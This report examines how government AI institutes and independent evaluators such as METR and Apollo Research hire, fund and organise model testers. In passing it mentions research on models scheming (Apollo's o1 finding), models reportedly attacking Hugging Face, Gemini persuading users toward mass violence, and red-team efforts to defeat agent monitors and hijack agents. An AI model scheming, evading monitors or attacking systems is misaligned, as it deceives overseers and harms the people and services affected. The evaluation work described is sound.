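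UK AISI says that it has a "unique structure within the government" that lets it operate like a startup. The taskforce that came before it had less freedom than a startup. The Treasury controlled its spending as it did the rest of the department's, and recruits had to follow the usual rules on conflicts of interest and on the jobs that officials may take after they leave. Hogarth sold an early investment in Anthropic when he took the post. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and, when he spoke to The New York Times in 2026, looked likely to reach $900 billion.

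The government tried to make up for lower pay with computing power and access to models. The taskforce aimed to give its researchers the same resources they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. It started with help from the data science team at 10 Downing Street, and supported the construction of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. By November 2026, UK AISI had priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In June 2023, the leading companies had also promised early access to their models. This was an unusual attraction for evaluators, who would mostly test one company's models if they worked at a developer. Beaumont wrote that the institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025.

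Well-known recruits helped to attract others. In July 2023, a candidate told Hogarth and Rajkumar that they would probably never get someone like Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Irving joined as a research director in February 2024, together with Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had worked with DeepMind since its early days. When Hogarth announced their appointments, he invited any researcher who wanted to work with Irving, Summerfield, Gal and Leung to apply. In October 2024, Irving wrote *Why I joined AISI* because people considering a similar move kept asking him about his.

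After leaving the institute, Irving still recommended the move. He told Tom Reed in *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* (2026) that government researchers work close to national security staff and policymakers. Other governments also paid more attention to studies by independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research when UK AISI presented them alongside its own. His main argument was that developers already employ many safety researchers, so one more adds less there than in a government. He accepted that it would probably be bad if they all left at once. Irving helped build the institute and is hardly neutral about it, but he has also worked for AI developers.

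UK AISI also looked abroad for staff. In May 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit people there. Xander Davies, an American who leads its red team in London, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

Some staff call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", which describes an attitude more than a contract, although the taskforce's rules did refer to appointments that would end. Several senior people have treated the job as temporary. Krueger returned to academia after six months, and Irving stayed for a little over two years.

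### How the new name changed recruitment

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on the criminal misuse of AI, including its use to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute's remit had included bias and misinformation when Sunak opened it in 2023.

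Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and for most of the technical staff he seems to have been right. They had been testing models for autonomous behaviour and for help with chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks since at least early 2024, and they continued to do so. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle also included the loss of human control among the subjects they would study. He repeated in a letter to Parliament later that month that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Some research on society also continued, including a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, which *Science* published in 2025.

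The rename had more effect on the specialists around this core, because the institute now had an obvious place for people who understood crime but no longer had one for researchers on bias. In May 2025 UK AISI published a research agenda, which also covered its hiring priorities, and listed criminal misuse alongside cyber and chemical-biological risks. That July, UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* reported that the institute was looking for someone to lead its criminal misuse work and a research engineer to evaluate AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and models that handle images or sound as well as text.

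The criminal misuse team planned to model the risks, do technical research and design responses, although the institute had not yet decided what those responses would be. This work is broader than evaluation and probably requires some knowledge of policing. Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, objected to the institute dropping subjects from its remit, not to its hiring.

The institute's leadership also reflects this emphasis on security. Adam Beaumont, who became director in 2025, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It is hard to say whether the new name attracted or deterred applicants, because the institute was expanding before and after the change.

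### What the money pays for

Published figures for UK AISI's budget differ because they cover different periods. The institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. A September 2026 column in Mint gives the same figure and adds that the government granted the institute £240 million in 2025. That would last a little over three and a half years at £66 million a year, so it is probably a multi-year settlement. The £360 million that The New York Times reported in May 2026 looks like a total since 2023. The taskforce's original £100 million plus the £240 million comes to £340 million, which leaves £20 million unexplained.

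On 24 October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The newspaper's £360 million total was already five months old, so it is a coincidence that it equals £240 million plus £120 million. If that total was right and the £120 million is all new money, the government has committed about £480 million since 2023. The new money equals nearly two years of the institute's current budget, but the report does not give the period over which the institute will receive it.

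The government presented the £120 million as part of a plan to protect infrastructure, public services and businesses against cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. The institute's part is to test the most powerful models before release. The plan also pays for AI tools that look for security flaws in critical infrastructure and sets aside £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats. The lab is separate from UK AISI and may well compete with it for biologists who understand AI. The Straits Times did not report how many new posts the institute or the lab would have.

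Salaries are probably a modest part of UK AISI's spending. If 100 technical staff all earned the £145,000 maximum, their pay would come to £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the annual budget. Pensions, taxes and other employees would add to that, but would still leave a lot for computing, contractors and research grants. A larger budget would let the institute hire more people, but would do little to narrow the gap between what a ministry and an AI company will pay for the same person.

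### Testing that depends on the companies' consent

UK AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The New York Times reported that the institute has no regulatory power and receives no information about how companies train their leading models. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called critical to giving it the power and independence it needed. Eighteen months later it still relied on voluntary cooperation. Ilott and Leung also stressed that the institute never endorsed a model as safe.

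Members of both houses of Parliament have questioned the arrangement. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records a House of Lords question about whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, emphasised its commitment to scientific research. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that the institute's analysis had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records the minister's reply that some of those images were already illegal and that discussions about further policy were continuing. The institute cannot order a company to change its product, so hiring more evaluators would not have resolved Dodds's complaint.

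The institute's access has also varied from model to model. In March 2026, the host of The Cognitive Revolution said in introducing his interview with Irving that voluntary cooperation was working well but that not every developer took part. In April, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Cabinet Office replied, in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, that UK AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release, but did not say in that reply whether the institute had received the Anthropic model.

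Beaumont wrote that developers keep working with UK AISI because its evaluations are rigorous, and that its biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic had exposed dozens of weaknesses. Irving thought the institute had already strengthened the companies' safeguards. These are the judgements of people who ran the institute, but companies would have little reason to keep sending models to testers who found nothing. Because the system is voluntary, a company can stop at any time. If several did, UK AISI would lose model access, one of the main things it can offer recruits.

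### New leaders and new tasks in 2026

By autumn 2026, most of the four researchers Hogarth had named in 2024 to attract applicants no longer worked full-time at the institute. Irving had left by August to co-found Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit. Leung, who became chief technology officer in 2024, had been dividing her time between the institute and Downing Street since August 2025, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would give up both full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons. In November UK AISI still listed Summerfield as a research director, but not Gal. The other research director was now Pawan Mudigonda, formerly of Google DeepMind, so the institute could still recruit senior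 people from the leading developers.

By September 2026, Henry de Zoete, a technology investor and former AI adviser to the prime minister, had succeeded Beaumont as the institute's director. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, an early letter to de Zoete, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had waited almost two months for the institute to respond to a request for a meeting.

On 30 November 2026 the institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer, who has worked there since it began. They warned that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times. They were very uncertain, but thought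 AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Reuters reported no plan for additional staff.

Burnham nevertheless gave the institute more work. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered its expertise to other governments and its independent evaluations to AI companies. Policy staff can do part of this work, but evaluating more models will need researchers and engineers, the staff the institute has always found hardest to hire.

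## How did the US institute and other government bodies hire evaluators?

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, while she was in Britain for the AI Safety Summit and in the same week that Britain announced its own testing institute. The Commerce Department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency responsible for the country's measurement standards. Unlike the British taskforce, it started as a small unit of an old scientific agency, with that agency's hiring rules and a budget that Congress sets every year.

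The institute still attracted some prominent people. Paul Christiano had led model alignment at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. He became the institute's head of AI safety and still held that post in July 2026, when Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the institute's technical staff was widely considered among the strongest in Washington. The institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and later that year it tested models jointly with UK AISI before their release.

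### Cuts, a new name and more work

The Trump administration began cutting federal staff soon after it took office in January 2025. Journalists reported in February that NIST might dismiss as many as 500 probationary employees. Probation covers the first year or two of a federal job, when employees are easiest to dismiss, so the cuts were a particular threat to the institute, which was little more than a year old. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the same month. It is unclear how many other people the institute lost.

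In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST's list of announcements. The new name dropped "safety", as the British institute's had four months earlier, and in both cases the technical work seems to have changed less than the name. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it had continued testing frontier models as it did under President Biden.

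CAISI's workload grew, however. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave it seventeen assignments, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. They include security research, tests of national-security risks, analysis of foreign competition, and voluntary standards. Congress did not increase CAISI's appropriation to pay for them.

By May 2026, CAISI had added agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. That month, the Commerce Department removed its description of the three newer agreements from its website without explanation. CAISI apparently kept working with the companies, since Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* named all five as partners that summer.

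Automation helps a small team do this much work. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) described a red-teaming system that generates attacks on AI agents, keeps the most successful ones and varies them to find stronger ones. To test whether outsiders could hijack an agent, CAISI built a copy of an office software suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files.

### Recruiting in December 2025

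On 19 December 2025, CAISI published a general call for software engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biosecurity experts, computational and structural biologists, and people who knew how to measure AI systems in real use. This mix is close to UK AISI's, with more emphasis on measurement, NIST's traditional work. NIST described CAISI as "a startup within government", much as UK AISI describes itself, and offered posts in San Francisco and Washington.

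The general call only collected expressions of interest. To be hired, candidates had to apply through the federal jobs website. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* explained how to do so for one vacancy, an AI research scientist on CAISI's Applied Systems team. The job, officially titled IT specialist, involved designing evaluations of AI systems in everyday use and looking for faults in existing methods, including red-teaming and automated scoring.

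Only US citizens could apply, which excluded the foreign researchers whom AI companies, universities and UK AISI can hire. Résumés could not exceed two pages, and NIST warned that reviewers would ignore anything beyond that. To get credit for earlier work, applicants had to list the dates and hours of each job. Academics usually apply for research posts with a full list of publications, so many would have needed to write a new résumé. The vacancy was open from 4 to 29 December, but NIST's notice is dated 19 December, so anyone who first heard of the job from the notice had ten days to apply, over Christmas.

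### What limits hiring

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and CAISI had received the same amount in each of the previous two years. This is a very small part of NIST's total budget, which House members seeking more money for the agency's AI work put at $1.85 billion in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

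The $10 million would cover about 51 salaries at $195,200, the top of the range in CAISI's December advert, with nothing left for pensions, computing or contractors.

Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, which includes part of a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. Temporary money is a poor basis for permanent jobs. The loan probably explains why comparisons with Britain differ. Transformer reported that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's. The Associated Press counted only the $10 million appropriation.

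Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has sponsored a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called the amount insufficient. When the House science committee considered the bill in June 2026, he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer also reported that a House rule stops such bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was then $20 million.

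Obernolte repeated his estimate at a hearing in July, the day after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* quoted him saying CAISI would need "closer to $100 million a year". He has not published a breakdown, so it is unclear how many evaluators he has in mind. The sum is at least plausible, because it would put CAISI's budget slightly above UK AISI's, which is roughly $80 million by the Associated Press's ratio. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment.

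The administration asked for a smaller increase. NIST told its advisory committee in June 2026 that the budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. On 8 November the Associated Press still gave CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year, which suggests that the increase had not arrived.

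A larger budget would not remove the limits on individual pay. Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood explain these limits in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal employees, stopped at $195,200 in 2025, which was also the maximum in CAISI's advert. Bonuses can raise total pay to $250,600. To pay more, an agency needs special permission from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.

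Recruits who take a pay cut to move to government may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies to avoid conflicts of interest, and AI companies pay much of their compensation in shares. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the July hearing that the people needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to have the resources to bring them in for "tours of duty", a phrase some UK AISI staff use for their own jobs.

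Federal hiring is also slow. Agencies normally have to rank candidates by a fixed procedure and follow rules about interviews, which are meant to prevent favouritism. Until 2028, an exemption called direct-hire authority lets them skip most of this for technical AI jobs. Salvador and colleagues note that the exemption makes it easier to choose among applicants but does little to attract them, so pay is probably the larger obstacle. They also blame low prestige and diversity programmes, but their evidence for these is weaker. For the prestige of government work, they cite an article from 1955.

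CAISI's other difficulty is that no law establishes it. Lutnick could rename the institute and change its purpose without asking Congress, and a later commerce secretary could do the same or close it. That is a risk for anyone leaving a secure job to work there. UK AISI has no founding statute either, but the British government has promised it more money over longer periods.

Obernolte's bill would put CAISI into law, making jobs there more secure, and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The science committee approved the bill unanimously. The approved version would also limit the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, although these are the recruits it needs most. Obernolte proposed removing the limit but withdrew the amendment because he did not know what the right number was.

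### Using other organisations' staff

CAISI gets around some of these limits by working with people employed elsewhere. Its December call offered guest-researcher positions and collaborations with nonprofits as well as federal jobs. Federal agencies can also borrow staff from universities and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and share the cost with their employers. Salvador and colleagues recommend making more use of the act and of part-time appointments of up to 130 days a year, which would let experts keep their private-sector jobs.

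Outside organisations also build tests for CAISI. NIST's March presentation lists research agreements with METR, the policy research organisation RAND, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, Carnegie Mellon University and the data company Scale AI, among others. These agreements give CAISI access to private benchmarks and let it share its improved versions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported an early product in October, a test called DualChem that should help government agencies judge the risks of using AI in chemistry. Without such a partner, CAISI would need more chemists and engineers.

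CAISI draws on other parts of the government for knowledge of weapons and intelligence. It chairs a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose members come from the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Specialists from these agencies help evaluate models in their own fields, and CAISI shares the findings with the agencies that need them.

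Mondaq's *NIST Expands Federal AI Capacity; Florida Proposes AI Bill Of Rights* reported in December 2025 that NIST was putting $20 million into two AI centres run by the nonprofit MITRE Corporation, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. That is twice CAISI's annual appropriation, although the centres mostly develop AI tools rather than test frontier models.

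These arrangements stretch a small budget, but partners have their own priorities, and METR and RAND want to hire many of the same people. Recruitment remains a problem for NIST, which ended its March presentation by asking its advisory committee how to hire AI researchers faster.

### Lost directors and a move towards the White House

CAISI had three leaders in four months in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and the White House removed him four days after he started. Transformer linked his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who runs NIST, then became acting director. CAISI still had no permanent director in early November.

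Burns's removal may have hurt recruitment for many jobs besides director. Many people who have tested frontier models did so at Anthropic or one of its few competitors, and they now have reason to wonder whether having worked there will count against them.

In June 2026, the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The December advert had listed research papers for publication as part of the Applied Systems team's work. Researchers who care about publishing would have a good reason to choose UK AISI or METR instead.

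Transformer also argued that UK AISI was more productive than CAISI, because developers' safety reports on GPT-5.6 and on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. But CAISI's agreements with developers provide for sharing results confidentially, so it may have found weaknesses that the companies did not attribute to it.

The institute changed its name again that autumn, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that Trump had begun calling AI "super intelligence" in September. NIST's general page on AI was titled *Super intelligence* by 30 September, and the name CAISSI was in use by 12 October. NIST's current page under that name still gives the center responsibility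 for voluntary testing agreements and for unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. Most published material still calls it CAISI.

In early October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates AI policy across the government under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. One of its leaders, Scott Kupor, runs the Office of Personnel Management and so has authority over exceptions to federal pay limits. That authority could help CAISI a great deal, but Hindustan Times reported no plan to raise evaluators' pay.

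The White House has taken more direct control of the institute's management. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story based on reporting by The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration would soften findings to please the industry, while others hoped that CAISI would gain influence and money. Losing three senior people from day-to-day work would be serious for such a small organisation.

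### How large are the government institutes?

NIST has not published a headcount for CAISI. The best available evidence is a July 2026 Transformer report that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, but Transformer did not say whether it counted all employees or only technical staff. If it used a total of about 200 employees for UK AISI, CAISI had fewer than 67. If it used the other common figure, roughly 100, CAISI had no more than 33. CAISI's budget is consistent with either estimate, so a precise number would be a guess.

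When the European Commission set up the EU's AI Office in May 2024, it planned for a larger staff, of more than 140. The office oversees the most capable general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The planned total included lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators as well as technology specialists, so it does not show how many people at the office can test a model.

Published staff numbers for the institutes in Japan, Singapore, Canada and Australia are too sparse to rank them by size. Even complete numbers would be hard to compare because the institutes are structured differently. Singapore put its institute at Nanyang Technological University, so its count might include university researchers who have other projects. Japan's institute is in a government-affiliated information technology agency, and its count might include officials on loan from ministries.

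## How did independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research grow?

UK AISI and CAISI both use outside testers that are only slightly older than they are. METR was one person's project in 2022, and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, opened in May 2023. The government institutes receive public budgets, however small, but METR and Apollo had to raise the money for every salary, so their growth has depended on who would fund them and whose money they would accept.

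### From ARC Evals to METR

Barnes's project was based at ARC but had little money. In July 2023, according to Giving What We Can's donor page *ARC Evals*, the project could have made good use of millions of dollars more over the next 18 months. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, had recommended a grant of $220,000.

ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC. On 4 December it became a separate nonprofit called METR, according to METR's *Updates*. Soon afterwards METR advertised four kinds of job, including research assistant, and offered $5,000 for referring a successful candidate. Many of the research assistants it had taken on earlier in 2023 were by then full-time researchers. There were few experienced evaluators to recruit, so METR was training some of its own. It also offered a bounty to outsiders for difficult, well-tested tasks for AI agents.

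Companies were already giving METR access to their models, but METR described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal agreements that committed developers to providing access.

METR had 20 employees in March 2024, including Barnes, according to TIME. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it as a 30-person nonprofit in April 2026, and Business Standard, relaying an interview Barnes gave Business Insider, put it at around 35 that summer. METR gained 19 people in its first 20 months or so, but only about 15 in the next 29, or roughly 26% a year. UK AISI's technical staff roughly tripled over about the same period in which METR grew from 20 to 30.

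These figures appear to cover all employees. METR's website lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, and lists leaders and policy staff separately, so about 25 of the 35 are probably researchers and engineers, not counting any leaders who still do research.

METR's work changed more than its size did. METR lists one report on models' capabilities in 2023, three in 2024 and nine in 2025. Three of the nine covered Chinese models, which METR could test without the developers' participation because anyone could download them. In 2026 it had published only two such reports by late September, but by early November it had also completed eight other pieces of work: four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, two attempts to defeat developers' systems for monitoring their own AI agents, an assessment of risks at four companies, and an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. This work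 depends less on running a standard set of tests and more on judging whether a developer's reasoning is sound.

### How METR's rule on money affects its hiring

METR received its first large grant in October 2024. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors that works through the conference organisation TED. This was METR's share of about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with RAND, which mainly tests models for misuse. On 14 August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, more than four times its share of the 2024 grant. Its supporters include the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI.

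AI companies are missing from the list because METR has not accepted funding from them and takes no payment for assessing their models. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Barnes had earlier written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a set of forum posts, that METR was open to such gifts as long as they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule probably costs METR a lot of money, since people at AI companies are among the most likely to care about its work and be able to afford a large donation.

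METR does accept free use of the companies' models, including what it calls "significant free tokens". The Indian Express reported that companies give these credits in exchange for METR's help with testing, so they somewhat resemble payment in kind. An evaluator that had to buy the computing for every test would have less money for salaries. Barnes listed free access among the incentives that might conflict with METR's independence.

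The rule affects hiring because METR has to compete with AI developers on pay, and donors have to cover the cost since METR will not charge the developers. Barnes wrote that developers' arguments for the safety of their models increasingly depend on details of how they trained the models and built the safeguards. To judge those arguments, METR needs staff who might otherwise work for the developers. Barnes thought at the time that fundraising was limiting METR's recruitment to some degree.

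Refusing fees also means that METR's income doesn't grow with demand for its work. A company that sells tests can use the money from a new contract to hire another tester, but METR would have to persuade a donor before it could hire staff for extra reviews. METR can't offer recruits shares either. It advertises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, but a base salary is only part of what those companies pay.

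The $71 million in new commitments has probably removed most of the financial pressure for now. It amounts to about $2 million for each of METR's 35 employees, enough to pay them all $503,000 a year, the highest salary in METR's 2026 job adverts, for about four years. Barnes was already telling Business Insider that METR was short of talent rather than money.

### How Apollo Research grew and became a company

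Apollo Research also launched with too little money for its plans, and said in 2023 that it would hire once it had closed its funding gap. In its first recruitment round, it aimed to make two to four job offers for evaluators, depending partly on funding. Mikita Balesni, one of the two researchers then leading its evaluations, later moved to OpenAI and was among the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed.

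Apollo still grew quickly in its first year. Apollo Research (2024) reported that it had grown from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months by the end of May 2024. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) lists five more full-time hires by that December, which would bring the total to 20 if nobody had left. Not all of them were evaluators, since some staff worked on governance or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

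The later figures cover only parts of the organisation. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reported three people in a new San Francisco office, where Apollo hoped to have at least ten by the end of the year, and announced another office in Washington. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reported that six of Apollo's evaluators would work on a single project at OpenAI. Six people would have been a large part of Apollo's staff in 2024.

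Apollo has taken money from more kinds of client than METR. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a $2,178,700 grant, which followed earlier support in June 2023. By May 2024 Apollo had seven philanthropic funders and two commercial contracts. UK AISI had hired it to help build tests of deception, and Apollo had red-teamed OpenAI's service for customising models before its release. By December 2024 Apollo was earning money from governments and AI companies and beginning partnerships with Amazon and Microsoft.

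Apollo still found hiring difficult despite its mixed income. Its leaders spent so much time raising money that their research and management suffered. In its first year, it lost candidates to industry because it could not make offers quickly or with enough certainty, or match the salaries they expected. As of December 2024, it typically had nine months of funding in reserve. It wanted more money to pay what it called "less uncompetitive salaries", and was seeking long-term, recurring commitments of at least $1 million.

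In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) argued that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to serve at scale as a nonprofit. The venture capital firm 50Y led its first investment round, but Apollo did not disclose the amount. To avoid a giveaway of charitable assets, the new company bought intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price based on an outside firm's valuation.

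Apollo reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows to that size, for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission first. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who had already been an official adviser to Apollo since at least April 2024. The board had three seats at the time of the change, so the other two directors could outvote him unless he has a veto, and Apollo did not describe one.

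The investors' money was for a new product team. Its software, Watcher, monitors AI agents that write code and can block them when they do something they should not. Apollo Research has since advertised for product engineers, an engineering manager and security staff. Evaluations have become its second research priority, behind the question of whether future models will develop goals of their own and hide them, though Apollo still regards evaluations as central to that research. Its advert for an evaluation engineer, with a deadline in January 2026, described tests every couple of weeks on models from major developers. Apollo's total headcount is now a worse guide to how many evaluators it employs, because it also includes people who work on Watcher.

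### The other nonprofits and the commercial testers

METR and Apollo have drawn most of the attention, but several other nonprofits do similar work. SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology and builds some of CAISI's tests. Transluce develops tools for understanding how models behave, and Redwood Research studies how to keep an AI system under control even if it tries to evade its operators. Dated headcounts for these groups are scarce, but their projects can be very small. In October 2026, one person from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new weaknesses.

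Some nonprofits do work that a regulator would otherwise have to do. Founders Pledge, which directs donations from entrepreneurs, wrote that the EU AI Office has a mandate to enforce safety standards on risks such as manipulation but lacks the capacity. It recommended $500,000 for the nonprofit FAR.AI and $200,000 for Apart Research, which was running a six-month project to test models for manipulation. FAR.AI had already found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to support mass violence, though it refused direct requests for the same material. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The change depended on Google's willingness to act, since neither FAR.AI nor its donors could have required it.

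The commercial testers are harder to compare with the nonprofits because testing frontier models is only part of what they sell. Alice (2026), announcing a $140 million investment round that August, said it had more than 150 researchers studying how AI systems fail or how people can manipulate them, over four times METR's entire staff. Alice listed Anthropic, Google and Cohere as clients and claimed to work with 8 of the 10 leading AI developers. Its annual revenue was approaching $100 million.

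Alice published these figures while celebrating new funding and did not break them down by type of work. Its business grew out of tracking fraud and extremism on social platforms, and it also protects ordinary companies' chatbots and agents. Its 150 researchers probably do red-teaming in a broad sense, but only some are likely to be testing unreleased models for Anthropic or Google. Counting them all as equivalent to METR's evaluators would greatly overstate how many people can test for dangerous capabilities.

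Irregular, Gray Swan and Haize Labs also sell testing. Irregular focuses on models' hacking abilities, Gray Swan runs public contests to break models' safeguards, and Haize Labs automates attacks on models. In November 2026, the AI company Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, joined Apollo, METR and Transluce in a programme that gives outsiders access to OpenAI's internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

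### Who should pay for outside testing?

An evaluator that depends on developers' fees has a reason to keep them happy, because a developer that dislikes its findings can give the next contract to another tester. The evaluator could stop its elicitation a little early or choose a milder threat without falsifying anything, and a reader of the report might never know. The conflict of interest is greater when the evaluator also advises developers. By May 2024 Apollo had advised one developer on the part of its safety framework that dealt with deception, which Apollo also tests for.

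Apollo's record is some evidence that fees from AI companies do not always soften an evaluator's reports. In December 2024, when part of its income came from AI companies, Apollo tested OpenAI's model o1 before release and published its own paper alongside OpenAI's. It found that o1 and several other leading models were capable of scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that their developers or users had not given them. The press covered the finding widely, often in terms unfavorable to OpenAI, and OpenAI was still working with Apollo two years later. But the finding did not stop OpenAI from releasing o1 as planned. Stronger evidence would be a company rehiring a paid evaluator whose report had led to an expensive delay.

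The main argument for accepting fees is that philanthropy can't pay for testing on the scale that governments and developers now want. Apollo, for example, lost recruits early on while its leaders were looking for grants. The European example also supports this argument, because an arrangement is fragile if a regulator responsible for a market of hundreds of millions of people has to depend on donors for $700,000 of testing work.

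METR, by contrast, raised $71 million in six months without taking money from AI companies, and its main difficulty became hiring rather than income. Its success is a poor guide to other evaluators' prospects, because METR is known for a famous chart of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Donors who will give it millions may not do the same for an unknown group testing for manipulation or biological risks. Philanthropy seems able to support a few trusted organisations very well, but routine tests of every important model would cost much more and need funding every year.

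It is also unclear whether private investors will fund the testing that philanthropy can't. Apollo raised its investment to build a product, and it still relies on philanthropy for some of its governance work and research. Investors usually want a product that many customers can buy, but only a handful of companies need someone to examine an unreleased frontier model. A company that sells protection against misbehaving AI also benefits commercially from showing that AI misbehaves, so Apollo's critics might worry as much about exaggeration as about leniency. Donors could influence METR in a similar way, since many of them give because they are worried about AI, although METR's willingness to report its own doubts and internal disagreements counts in its favour.

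Government contracts give evaluators income that doesn't come from AI developers or donors. METR earns a small part of its income by advising the EU AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems, and UK AISI has paid Apollo for work. Governments are still small customers. CAISI's appropriation could not fund many outside teams even if CAISI spent none of it on its own staff. A government can also restrict publication, as the Trump administration did with CAISI's assessments in 2026.

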